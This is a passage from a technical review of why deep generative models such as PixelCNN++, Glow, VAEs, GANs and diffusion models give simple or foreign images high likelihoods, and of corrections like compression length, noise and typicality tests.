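| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.735 | 0.589 |
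| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.535 |

The correction reverses the worst failures and improves most of the other results. It does little for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose content overlaps with CIFAR-10's.

Glow did better on these two, reaching 0.736 and 0.716 with FLIF. Part of that comes from the test design, which compared out-of-distribution images with the training photographs instead of unseen ones. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs already had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training photographs under the same score, so Glow's S partly detects whether an image was in the training set. The corresponding figure for PixelCNN++ was 0.514, so this problem hardly affects the table.

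The choice of compressor acts as a parameter of the score, although Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free. In telling clothing from digits, PixelCNN++ scored 0.967 with FLIF, 0.821 with PNG and 0.687 with JPEG2000. Glow was near-perfect with FLIF (0.997) but no better than guessing with JPEG2000 (0.493). No compressor was best in every test, since JPEG2000 gave the highest score on house numbers.

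### Equal file lengths, unequal likelihoods

Umapathi and colleagues looked for images for which the usual relationship between file length and likelihood does not hold. They used two kinds of artificial image and a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10.

Single-colour images were again one of the kinds tested. Their PNG files were all nearly the same length, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. If the logarithms are base 2, as in the team's version of the complexity score, the least probable colour takes 6.5 bits per dimension. That is more than twice what PixelCNN++ uses for an average photograph and not far below the 8 bits of uniform guessing.

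The other kind of image repeats a sequence of random colours, row by row, until the image is full. A sequence of two colours alternates from pixel to pixel, and one of 50 colours repeats every 50 pixels. For these images, the file length varied from about 250 bits to about 25,000, which is slightly more than the length of the uncompressed image, while the log-likelihood barely changed. JPEG and FLIF gave similar results for both kinds of image, as did taking the shortest of the three files.

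A general compressor can exploit any regularity its format can express, including ones that never occur in photographs. PNG can store each value as its difference from a neighbouring one and replace a repeated string with a reference to its earlier occurrence. A field of magenta and a field of grey both become one colour followed by a long run of zeros. For a repeating sequence, PNG stores one full copy and some references to it, so the file grows with the length of the sequence being repeated.

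A trained network can exploit only the regularities that helped it predict its training images. Photographs rarely repeat an arbitrary string of 50 colours, so learning to copy one would have done little to improve PixelCNN++'s predictions during training. Each pixel in the string is therefore about as hard for the network to predict as the one before, whether or not the same colours appeared in the row above.

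The result for single colours is more surprising, because a network does learn from photographs that flat areas stay flat. It seems to have learned this mainly for the colours in its training images. For an unfamiliar colour, it may predict too wide a range of values or centre its prediction on a more common shade. Under the PixelCNN++ formula with one component, either mistake could produce the 6.5 bits. A prediction centred on the correct value with a scale of 20 takes 6.3 bits, and one centred seven or eight levels away with a scale of 2 takes about 6.5. Because the image is uniform, the network repeats its mistake at nearly every pixel, while the compressor has to store the unusual colour only once.

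So the simplest possible image can have a very low likelihood. This need not contradict Serrà and colleagues' average, since the two ends of a range don't show how common low-likelihood colours are. Such colours must have been rare in their network, because single-colour images had the higher likelihood in 99.4% of the pairings. The two networks also differed in depth, width and number of logistic components, and any of these differences could affect how well the rule about flat areas extends to new colours.

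The counterexamples undermine the theory behind the correction more than its detection of single colours. Suppose two single-colour images have files of 250 bits each, and the network needs 500 bits for one and 20,000 for the other. Their scores are 0.08 and 6.43. Both are far above the −1.07 of an average photograph, so the method correctly classifies both images as foreign. But complexity can't explain the large difference between the scores, because the files are equally long.

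Umapathi and colleagues also compared the correction with their own method, stirring. On colour images, stirring had an average AUROC about 14% higher than the PNG correction, and about 5% higher than a version of the correction that used the shortest of three files for each image. An unusual colour should have less effect on stirring, because it affects an image and its rotated copies about equally.

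### How brightness alone can change the score

The likelihood of a uniform image can also depend on its brightness for a purely mathematical reason. In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan, U and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by using variational autoencoders to score uniform images at every brightness level from black to white. With a model trained on images of clothing, the likelihoods formed a U shape, highest at black and white and lowest at mid-grey.

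The decoder of this model described each pixel, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by a continuous Bernoulli distribution:

p(x) = C(λ) λˣ (1 − λ)¹⁻ˣ

The factor C(λ) makes the total probability 1. The single parameter λ determines both the average and the spread, so a distribution with an average of 0.5 must be flat, with a density of 1 everywhere. A distribution with an average of 0.05, which is nearly black, must be concentrated near zero, and its density at 0.05 is about 7.4.

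Even a perfect reconstruction therefore scores about 2 nats higher for each nearly black pixel than for each mid-grey one, or about 2,000 nats higher over 1,024 pixels. When Chauhan and colleagues calculated the score of a perfect reconstruction at each brightness, the curve nearly matched the trained model's bias. Almost all of the bias here comes from the output distribution rather than from what the network learned about clothing.

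A categorical output, which gives each of the 256 values its own probability as the original PixelCNN does, has no such built-in bias, because it could in principle put all its probability on any value. Yet an autoencoder with this output, trained on faces, produced a similar U shape. The appendices to the 2021 version attribute it to an edge effect. Near mid-grey, the network spreads its probability over values on both sides of the target, but at black or white there are no values beyond the end of the range, so the probability concentrates there. This part of the bias is learned, since it depends on how uncertain the network is.

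PixelCNN++ is closer to the categorical case. Its scale is separate from its location, so its predictions need not be broad in the middle of the range, although its formula favours the two end values.

To correct the bias, Chauhan and colleagues subtracted the log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction. For the categorical output, they instead subtracted the average log-probability the model gave each brightness level in training. They also stretched every image to a similar contrast. Together, these changes gave a perfect AUROC for clothing against digits and raised the AUROCs for faces against other natural images from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. Training on images with randomly altered brightness and contrast did not help, which suggests that the problem is not simply a lack of varied examples.

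With CIFAR-10 as the training set, however, the corrected AUROCs were only between 0.37 and 0.66, except on random noise. Brightness and contrast can therefore explain much of the failure on collections with a consistent layout, such as faces, but not the failure on varied photographs.

### Flat segments in brain recordings

The preference for uniform inputs also occurs outside images, for example in models of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained flow-matching models on two-second EEG segments from 19 electrodes, using recordings from two hospitals. When they ranked the unaltered test segments from one hospital by likelihood, completely flat segments ranked highest and segments with high-amplitude disturbances ranked lowest.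 The top-ranked segments would be useless to a clinician because a flat trace contains almost no information about the brain.

Bomatter and Gouk also altered the recordings and tested whether likelihood could detect the changes:

| Alteration | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Removing frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Removing frequencies below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Shuffling all the electrodes | 0.823 | 0.879 |

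Removing the high frequencies smooths the signal, and the smoothed segments had the higher likelihood in at least 98% of random pairings. Removing the low frequencies had a much weaker effect, although they usually carry most of an EEG's power. The model therefore seems to respond more to smoothness from one moment to the next than to low amplitude. Similarly, faint noise removed the advantage that house numbers had under Glow. Shuffling the electrodes keeps each trace equally smooth but breaks the relations between traces, and likelihood ranked these altered segments correctly.

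More training data made likelihood worse at detecting another kind of smoothing, caused by changing the sampling rate, so poor training is an unlikely explanation. These models don't predict one value at a time, so the result supports a general preference for predictable signals rather than one specific to autoregressive models.

### When file length is a good substitute

Averaging the corrected score over a collection q shows what the correction depends on. As in the earlier ratios, the entropy of the collection cancels, leaving approximately

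average D × S = KL(q ‖ network) − KL(q ‖ compressor)

The first distance measures how unfamiliar the collection is to the network, and the second measures how inefficient the compressor is on the same images, which does not depend on the training data. The correction works well if the compressor is about equally inefficient on every collection. Otherwise, images that the compressor handles badly get low scores and look familiar.

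*The Signal in the Noise* tested the PNG version in 2026 with flow-matching models trained on three collections, including two that Serrà and colleagues had not trained on:

| Training images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
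| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

In all four pairings that include faces, the faces tended to have the higher corrected score, even when the model had trained on faces. This is probably because PNG compresses these small faces relatively efficiently, which outweighs what the network learned. The choice of network also matters, since with Chauhan and colleagues' autoencoder trained on faces, the same correction detected house numbers better than their own method did.

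Simple subtraction also assumes that each extra bit of file length accounts for exactly one extra bit of negative log-likelihood. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found that this fails for some collections. They instead modelled file length jointly with the probability of the noise that a flow maps each image to. Their method treats an image as foreign if the combination of the two values is unusual, and it detected every foreign collection they tried. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) divides a score for detecting memorised training images by the length of the JPEG file, after finding the same link between complexity and likelihood in another recent type of flow.

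Lu and colleagues report that the preference for simple images remains after a JPEG correction. The corrected Glow ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity as measured by JPEG. But they define JPEG complexity as the negative of the file length and call the corrected score "Glow+JPEG complexity". If they added the two, as the name suggests, they penalised long files, which would strengthen the preference for simple images. Serrà and colleagues' score compensates for long files, so this result would not test their correction.

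Compressed file length is a good guide to likelihood among ordinary photographs, because images with smooth areas and similar neighbouring pixels tend to have both short files and high likelihoods. It is unreliable for images with unusual colours or exact repetition, and for any kind of image that one compressor handles better than another. Using a second network trained on the same photographs, as in the full-to-local ratio, should reduce these problems, because both networks are likely to assign low probability to an unfamiliar colour.

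## Whether the high score of handwritten 1s and blue skies is an error

An image can also get a very high score within its own collection because it is plain. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019) found this for handwritten 1s and for photographs with plain blue backgrounds. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN) rather than an autoregressive model. In a GAN, a generator turns random codes into images and learns to fool a critic, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

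A GAN does not report likelihoods, so Krusinga and colleagues computed a density for each generated image x from the code z that produced it:

p(x) = p(z) / √det(JᵀJ)

The matrix J contains the rate at which each pixel value changes with each of the code's 100 numbers. If a small change in the code alters many pixels, the generator spreads its probability over a larger region, and the density is lower. An image that stays mostly black when the code changes slightly has a high density. Real images come without a code, so the group trained another network, a regressor, on generated images with known densities to predict the log-density from the image alone.

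The scores passed two basic checks. Unseen images had nearly the same range of scores as training images, and the lowest-scoring of 50,000 generated images were malformed. But the highest-scoring MNIST digits were all 1s, and the lowest-scoring ones had loops. A model trained on MNIST without any 1s still gave the 1s in the full test set the highest scores. Among CIFAR-10 photographs, the top scores went to small objects against plain blue backgrounds. The same CIFAR-10 model scored MNIST digits even higher, and they made up most of the top 1,024 images in the two collections combined. A PixelCNN++ model that Ren and colleagues trained on clothing also gave its highest digit likelihoods mostly to 1s.

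Krusinga and colleagues argue that the densities these models assign are often accurate but hard to interpret. Images of 1s are very similar, so they occupy a small region where the density is high, and many airplane photographs have similar blue skies. Other researchers think the models assign inaccurate densities to images unlike their training data.

### What a perfect model would prefer

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* gives the average number of bits that images from a source q take under a model p as H(q) + KL(q ‖ p). This formula also shows how a model without errors would rank images. A perfect model matches its training source exactly, so the training images take H(p) bits on average. Images from q have a higher average likelihood than the training images whenever H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) is less than H(p).

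If each digit makes up a tenth of the training source and no digit could pass for another, the KL term for each digit taken alone is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The ranking of the digits then depends only on how much the images of each digit vary. Most 1s are a single stroke that differs in slant, thickness and position, so they should take fewer bits than 8s. The high score of 1s is therefore correct when they are part of the training data.

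The same reasoning applies to images that a perfect model hardly ever generates. Suppose the model divides a total probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ equally among 2¹⁰⁰ plain images, and the rest equally among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ busy ones. A plain image then takes 150 bits to encode and a busy one 1,000, so every plain image is far more probable than any busy one. Yet the model would generate a plain image only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, because there are so many more busy images.

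If a model generates a certain kind of image with probability s, that rarity adds at least log₂(1/s) bits to the average number needed to encode such an image. For a kind generated once in a million samples, the minimum is only about 20 bits. Glow needed about 3,300 fewer bits to encode a house number than a photograph, so rarity alone need not cancel such an advantage.

These are averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also derive a guarantee for individual pairs of images. If μ is the average advantage of the foreign images and σ is the standard deviation of the difference within random pairs, the foreign image has the higher likelihood in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. When μ is three times σ, this lower bound is about 89%.

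### Whether the training source could produce a house number

This explanation requires the training source to produce foreign images at least occasionally. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) think it more plausible that the source never does. They would not expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, even after drawing infinitely many images from the same source. The correct probability of a house number would then be zero, and a perfect model would separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images without error.

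Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that if the two sources share no images, the KL term is infinite under a perfect model, whatever the entropies. Real models assign nonzero likelihood to images from the source they were not trained on, which suggests to them that poor fit may be part of the problem.

The error could involve very little probability. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a source produces a million images with equal probability, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image is then slightly more probable than any familiar one, but the average log-likelihood of the familiar images falls by only about 0.01 nats, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average falls by only about 0.0001 nats.

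There are 256³, or about 16.8 million, single-colour images. If a model wrongly gave them a total probability of one in a million, in equal shares, each would take about 44 bits to encode, compared with about 8,970 for an average CIFAR-10 photograph under PixelCNN++. The mistake would add only about a millionth of a bit to the encoding of the average photograph, far too little to show up in a test score. Maximum likelihood training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it.

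Training a model against foreign images can correct its preference for simple ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihoods of foreign images and found that the likelihoods of familiar images could stay high, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found for flows. A model can therefore score familiar images well without this preference. However, this method requires choosing the foreign images in advance.

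A model that misfits the data in a simpler way, like the single bell curve in Theis and colleagues' example, can even assign its highest density to a value that is highly atypical of the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that image models probably have similar faults.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the sources overlap. For example, removing every digit labelled "1" from the training data does not necessarily remove every image that looks like a 1, because some people write a 7 with a barely visible bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 1s have an entropy of 60 bits and the other digits have an average negative log-likelihood of 120 bits. A perfect model would give 1s the higher average log-likelihood as long as at least about one in 10¹⁸ images looked like a 1. A dataset of 60,000 digits is too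 small to distinguish that share from zero.

### A model that is perfect by definition

Scoring a model's own samples avoids this uncertainty, because the model's distribution is the true distribution of those samples. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that a flow trained on clothing images gave notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to MNIST digits. Since flows trained on clothing do not generate digits, a distribution can give higher densities to images it practically never produces than to those it does produce. The result does not settle whether the true distribution of clothing images has the same property.

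Kamkari and colleagues explain the high densities with geometry. Suppose nearly all the probability lies in a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, one unit long and wide and 10⁻⁷ units thick. One millionth of the probability lies in a thread of the same length that is 10⁻⁷ units thick in both other directions. The thread has one ten-millionth of the sheet's volume, so its probability density is ten times as high, even though only one sample in a million comes from it.

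This also explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. If the training images lay on the thread and the foreign ones on the sheet, the foreign images would need over ten million times as much probability as the training images to have a higher density, and the model would then generate almost nothing but foreign images. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to discrete images, so the number of possible images replaces volume.

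Kamkari and colleagues are closer to Zhang's view on whether the high score is an error. They think a generally good model can differ from the true data distribution in regions of tiny volume, and that shared local features explain why simple images from other datasets fall in these regions. Their detection method accepts an image only if it has both a high likelihood and a high local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the image could vary while remaining probable under the model. The method matched or exceeded the best previous results using the same networks as earlier methods.

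An imperfect model can also be a better detector than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source, so they knew its density exactly. They then trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from the first. The second model fit new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true density. Yet its AUROC for distinguishing the samples from CelebA faces was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density, because its errors lowered the likelihoods of faces more than those of the samples.

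### What happened to the withheld 1s

Handwritten 1s score highest even after they are removed from the training data, so crowding among the training 1s cannot explain the score. Krusinga and colleagues suggest instead that the black background makes 1s close to many other digits, pixel by pixel. But the model would then be extrapolating from a feature that 1s share with the training digits, which can produce a high score whether or not the source would ever produce a 1.

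The experiment also estimates the GAN's density with a regressor instead of measuring it directly. A generator trained without 1s may have no code that produces one, in which case its density for a 1 is zero. The regressor may give 1s a high score simply because it learned from generated images that more black means a higher density. The sanity checks do not rule this out, because they used images from the training source or from the generator.

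PixelCNN++ provides stronger evidence because it computes the likelihood of any image directly. The clothing model was trained on no digits, so neither crowding nor a regressor can explain its high scores for 1s, which leave most of the frame black. If the source of the clothing images never produces digits, every likelihood the model gives a digit is too high. The blue skies were in the training data, so their high scores may be correct, as may those of the 1s that remained in training.

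### Blurred photographs and cartoons

Diffusion models also assign higher likelihoods to simple images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found this in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* by searching for images with very high likelihoods. A diffusion model can add a little new randomness at each denoising step. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level and then stops adding randomness. This produces the most probable result from that point for Gaussian data, and approximates it for real images.

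The sampler produced blank images when it left out the randomness from a high noise level onward, cartoon-like drawings from a moderate level, and blurry pictures from a low level. The training data contained no cartoons, yet these images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples that the group checked at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the sampler's images.

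Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs from FFHQ-256, a collection of faces at 256 by 256 pixels. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, as measured by the size of its PNG file. However, this figure comes from 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, including no blur, so six-sevenths of the images were blurred. The correlation among unaltered faces could be much lower.

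Even a perfect model could give blurred images higher scores. Suppose every pixel value in a photograph is the sum of a smooth underlying value and independent Gaussian grain. The most probable version of the photograph has no grain, although a camera that always adds grain would almost never produce it. The grainless version's log-density is higher than that of an average version by 0.72 bits per dimension, or about 142,000 bits for a colour image of this size.

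Rectified flows, which learn nearly straight paths from noise to images, seem to behave in the same way. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, the unseen CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihoods are visibly simpler than those with the lowest, though the paper shows only selected examples. It also reports how strongly compressed file size correlates with a related measure, the model's error in reconstructing an image from a noisy copy. The correlation was 0.83 on unseen CIFAR-10 images and 0.60 on training images. It may be lower on training images because the model memorised some of them, which would help it reconstruct even complex ones.

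### Lowering the likelihood with noise

If low entropy gives foreign images their advantage, raising their entropy should remove it. Kim and Yoon tested this in 2026 by adding Gaussian noise to house numbers and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 at a standard deviation of about 0.01. Lu and colleagues found the same reversal with faint noise. Kim and Yoon also prove a lower bound, in nats, on the average advantage of the familiar images:

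average advantage ≥ (d/2) ln(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ model)

Here d is the number of pixel values, P the training source, Q the foreign source before the noise, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. As σ increases, the first term grows without limit while the other two stay the same. With enough noise, the foreign images must therefore score lower on average than the familiar ones, whatever they depict.

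In practice, the foreign images aren't labeled. Kim and Yoon's method compares each image with the training images, using features from a network already trained on a large photograph collection. The less an image resembles its closest match, the more noise the method adds before the flow computes the likelihood. Across ten pairs of datasets, this brought the likelihoods into the expected order.

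The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise and not the image. This supports the claim that the flow's likelihood mainly reflects entropy, but it also means the flow contributes little to recognising foreign images. The pretrained network measures the similarity, and the flow's likelihood then shows how much noise the method added.

### Why the reversal is rare in tables

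Likelihood works much better on tabular data, such as records with a few dozen measurements each. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other detection methods. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where its AUROC was 0.465. Eight of the other methods also scored below 0.5 on yeast, so that dataset seems hard in general.

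Kim and colleagues count a reversal as counterintuitive only if most other methods beat the flow and each of those methods does so by a substantial margin. None of the 47 datasets, including yeast, meets this definition. The definition is strict, because a single method that barely beats the flow rules a dataset out. The raw AUROCs are clearer evidence that reversals are rare.

One reason they propose is that tables have fewer dimensions. If an image consisted of independent parts and the foreign source had slightly less entropy in each, these small differences would add up, so the total advantage would grow with the number of parts. To test this, they converted images into roughly independent components and trained flows on different numbers of them. The AUROCs were:

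| Training images | Foreign images | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

With fewer components, both the reversals and the correct ranking became weaker, as the theory predicts. But removing components also discards information about the images, which could weaken the rankings by itself. All three reversals remained at 30 components, and many tables have at least that many columns, so the number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation.

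The other proposed reason is that columns in a table depend on each other less than neighbouring pixels do. The group estimated how many independent directions of variation each dataset has, as a share of its total number of dimensions. The share was about 0.4% for CIFAR-10, about 2% for MNIST, and between 39% and 81% for four tabular datasets. When dependence is weaker, a model can learn fewer general rules, such as "flat areas stay flat", that also apply to foreign data. The type of anomaly may matter too. A faulty machine or a fraudulent payment could easily produce more varied records than normal operation does, in which case entropy would help detection.

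### Scoring the code instead of the pixels

To make densities easier to interpret, Krusinga and colleagues proposed scoring the GAN's code instead of the image. They changed the training so that a network could recover the code from a generated image, and trained a new regressor to predict p(z), the density of the code. This score leaves out the factor √det(JᵀJ), which measures how strongly the pixels respond to the code.

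The highest-scoring MNIST images now included a variety of digits. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, photographs scored above MNIST digits, and the top photographs showed large, clearly defined objects. The lowest-scoring photographs included a car with its hood open and airplanes against a green sky, which are unusual in the everyday sense. The evidence consists of example images and histograms, and the only other dataset tested was MNIST, which looks nothing like CIFAR-10. Since images from another dataset may have no code at all, their scores again depend on how the regressor extrapolates.

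The formula shows why smoothness matters less. The density of a code depends only on its distance from the origin. For random codes of 100 numbers, the log density has a standard deviation of only about 7 nats, whatever the images look like. An image with a flat background gets its advantage mainly from the factor that the new score omits.

But p(z) is not the density of the image, and a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that densities are therefore less meaningful than researchers had assumed, even without estimation errors. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range. The density of x² is 5 where x = 0.1 but only about 0.56 where x = 0.9. Squaring loses no information here, yet it makes the first value appear nine times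 as probable as the second. Scoring codes instead of pixels is also a choice of coordinates, and it needs some justification beyond the density.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out a limit to this argument. A change of coordinates cannot give a positive density to an image that the source never produces, so if CIFAR-10's source never produces house numbers, a perfect model would reject them in any coordinates. The argument also does not apply to the probabilities that PixelCNN++ gives to images with discrete pixel values. Any reversible relabelling of those images leaves each probability unchanged, so the high likelihoods PixelCNN++ gives to 1s do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

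## The all-black image and the difference between probable and typical

The image to which a model gives the highest probability can be one that it almost never generates. Dalal, Li and Taori (2019), in *Autoregressive Models*, trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and measured what several kinds of image cost under it:

| Images | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.008 | 25 |
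| All white | 0.16 | 490 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.1 | 6,450 |
| Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.92 | 8,970 |
| Samples from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 | 6.52 | 20,030 |

The PixelCNN++ formula favours both ends of the brightness range equally, so the difference between black and white must come from what the network learned. On average, the network gives each black value a probability of about 0.994 (0.008 bits) and each white value about 0.90 (0.16 bits).

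The GAN samples take more than twice as many bits to encode as real photographs, although Dalal and colleagues describe the two as visually indistinguishable. As the GAN trained, its samples improved on a standard measure of image quality, but their likelihood under PixelCNN++ hardly changed. Faint irregularities left by the generator may be the reason. Noise of less than two brightness levels, which a viewer would hardly notice, was enough to reverse Glow's ranking of house numbers and photographs.

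### Changing the pixels to raise the likelihood

If a high likelihood made an image realistic, adjusting an image's pixels until its likelihood stopped rising would produce a realistic image. Dalal and colleagues tried this with a PixelCNN++ trained on MNIST. They started from three real digits, three images of random noise, and uniform black, grey and white images. At each step they computed how a small change in each pixel would affect the log-likelihood, then changed the pixel values in the direction that should raise it.

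No new digits appeared. The noisy and grey images developed lines that looked like pieces of pen strokes, which fits a model that has mostly learned how a stroke continues from one pixel to the next. All the images accumulated noise, including the real digits. The real digits began at 0.6 bits per dimension and jumped to 7 within a few steps, though they still looked the same.

Since the procedure was supposed to lower that number, it was failing as an optimiser, and the lines are weak evidence that the model prefers lines to digits. In a related experiment, Dalal's team trained a network to turn coloured digits into plain ones, rewarding it for a high PixelCNN++ likelihood. The network also produced lines, but these took about 3 bits per dimension, compared with 0.8 for real MNIST digits. PixelCNN++ therefore gave real digits far higher likelihoods than the lines, even though the training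 had not led the network to produce them.

Dalal's team blames vanishing gradients. A good model puts nearly all its probability in a thin region of image space that contains the realistic images, so the gradient elsewhere is too flat to give a direction. For PixelCNN++, overly steep gradients seem at least as likely an explanation. Away from the predicted value, the log-probability under a logistic distribution with scale s falls by about 1/s per brightness level, so a small s makes the gradient steep, and a step of ordinary size overshoots. With a location of −5 and a scale of 1, a black pixel takes 0.006 bits to encode. A pixel with a value of 3, which still looks black, takes 11.5 bits. A few such changes per row could account for much of the jump.

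### A coin that usually lands heads

The black image is different because its likelihood really is very high. A biased coin shows how the most probable outcome can still hardly ever occur. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and we record 100 tosses in order. Each head takes 0.152 bits to encode and each tail takes 3.32.

| Result | Bits per sequence | Number of sequences | Total probability |
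|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 15 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| 90 heads, 10 tails | 47 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.13 |

The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, and together they come up 13% of the time, while 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts.

Sander Dieleman's *typicality addendum* (2020) traces the mistaken intuition about such a coin to people's tendency to think of the number of heads and forget the order. Among the possible counts, 90 heads is the most probable and 100 is rare, but among the individual sequences, the one with all 100 heads is the most probable.

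The average information content of a sequence, which is the entropy of the source, is 46.9 bits. The typical set consists of the sequences whose information content is close to this average. MacKay (2003) uses the same probabilities in his textbook and gives the number of rare results in 100 tosses as about 10 ± 3. Sequences within two standard deviations of the mean, which have 84 to 96 heads, hold about 97% of the probability but make up only about one in a trillion of all possible sequences. The all-heads sequence lies outside the typical set because its probability is too high.

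It can seem odd for a set meant to hold most of the probability to leave out the most probable sequence, since including it would barely enlarge the set. The smallest set that holds 97% of the probability would start with 100 heads and add sequences in order of decreasing probability. The typical set is slightly larger than that, but it is easier to define, because membership depends only on how far a sequence's negative log probability is from the average.

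### Black images among the samples

Under the CIFAR-10 model, the black image takes about 25 bits, so the model should generate it roughly once in 25 million samples. It should generate the white one about once in 10¹⁴⁸. Any particular photograph of average code length has a probability of around 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰, but there are so many possible photographs that together they make up nearly all the samples. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on clothing that behaved this way. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried, yet they never saw the model generate one.

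Once in 25 million may even be a fair estimate of how often an all-black image occurs, since someone who collected that many small photographs could easily find one taken with the lens cap on. The black image's high likelihood is therefore not necessarily an error.

The black image lies outside the typical set and is also not typical in the everyday sense, but this agreement is a coincidence. Membership of the typical set depends only on an image's total code length in bits, and images with very different contents can have the same total.

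### Accepting only the usual range of likelihood

The coin suggests a simple repair: treat an image as foreign if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. Nalisnick and colleagues apply this to batches. For M images that all come from one source, they compute

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |

H is the average negative log-likelihood of familiar images, and ε̂ is the distance between H and the batch's average. The threshold is a value that ε̂ stays below for 99% of batches of M images, drawn repeatedly from familiar photographs that the model has not trained on.

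In principle, H should be the entropy of the model, estimated from the model's own samples. Detection worked markedly better when the researchers instead used the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. The test therefore checks whether a batch has about the same average negative log-likelihood as the training images. This is slightly different from checking whether the batch belongs to the model's typical set, though the two checks would agree for a perfect model.

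The table shows the percentage of batches that the test classified as foreign. False alarms on familiar images ran between 1% and 5%.

| Model and training images | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN, clothing | MNIST digits | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | NotMNIST letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glow, clothing | NotMNIST letters | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 42 | 100 | 100 |
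| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2 | 20 | 74 |

Larger batches help because averages vary less than single images. Suppose familiar photographs take 9,000 bits to encode on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and images of house numbers take 7,000. A single house number is only one standard deviation below the average, which is not unusual. The average of 25 familiar photographs has a standard deviation of 400 bits, so the average of 25 house numbers is five standard deviations below.

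Averaging likelihoods over a batch cannot distinguish two datasets whose average likelihoods are the same. PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost identical distributions of likelihood, so even batches of 25 letters passed as clothing. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average log-likelihood of CIFAR photographs was closer to that of the training faces than the average for unseen faces was, so any threshold on this distance that rejected the photographs would also reject the unseen faces. In both cases, images unlike the training data had likelihoods typical of it.

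The test also needs each batch to contain only one kind of image. By the averages in Dalal's table, a mixture of 22 house numbers and five GAN samples would take 2.92 bits per dimension, exactly as much as CIFAR-10 photographs, though the house numbers take fewer bits than the photographs and the GAN samples take more.

### One image at a time

A detector usually has to judge images singly. Dalal and colleagues tested the obvious rule, which accepts an image if its cost lies within two standard deviations of the training average. They compared it with a rule that sets only an upper limit on the cost, and with a method that ignores likelihood and looks at the features of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The percentages of images each rule accepted as CIFAR-10 were:

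| Images | Upper limit only | Both limits | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
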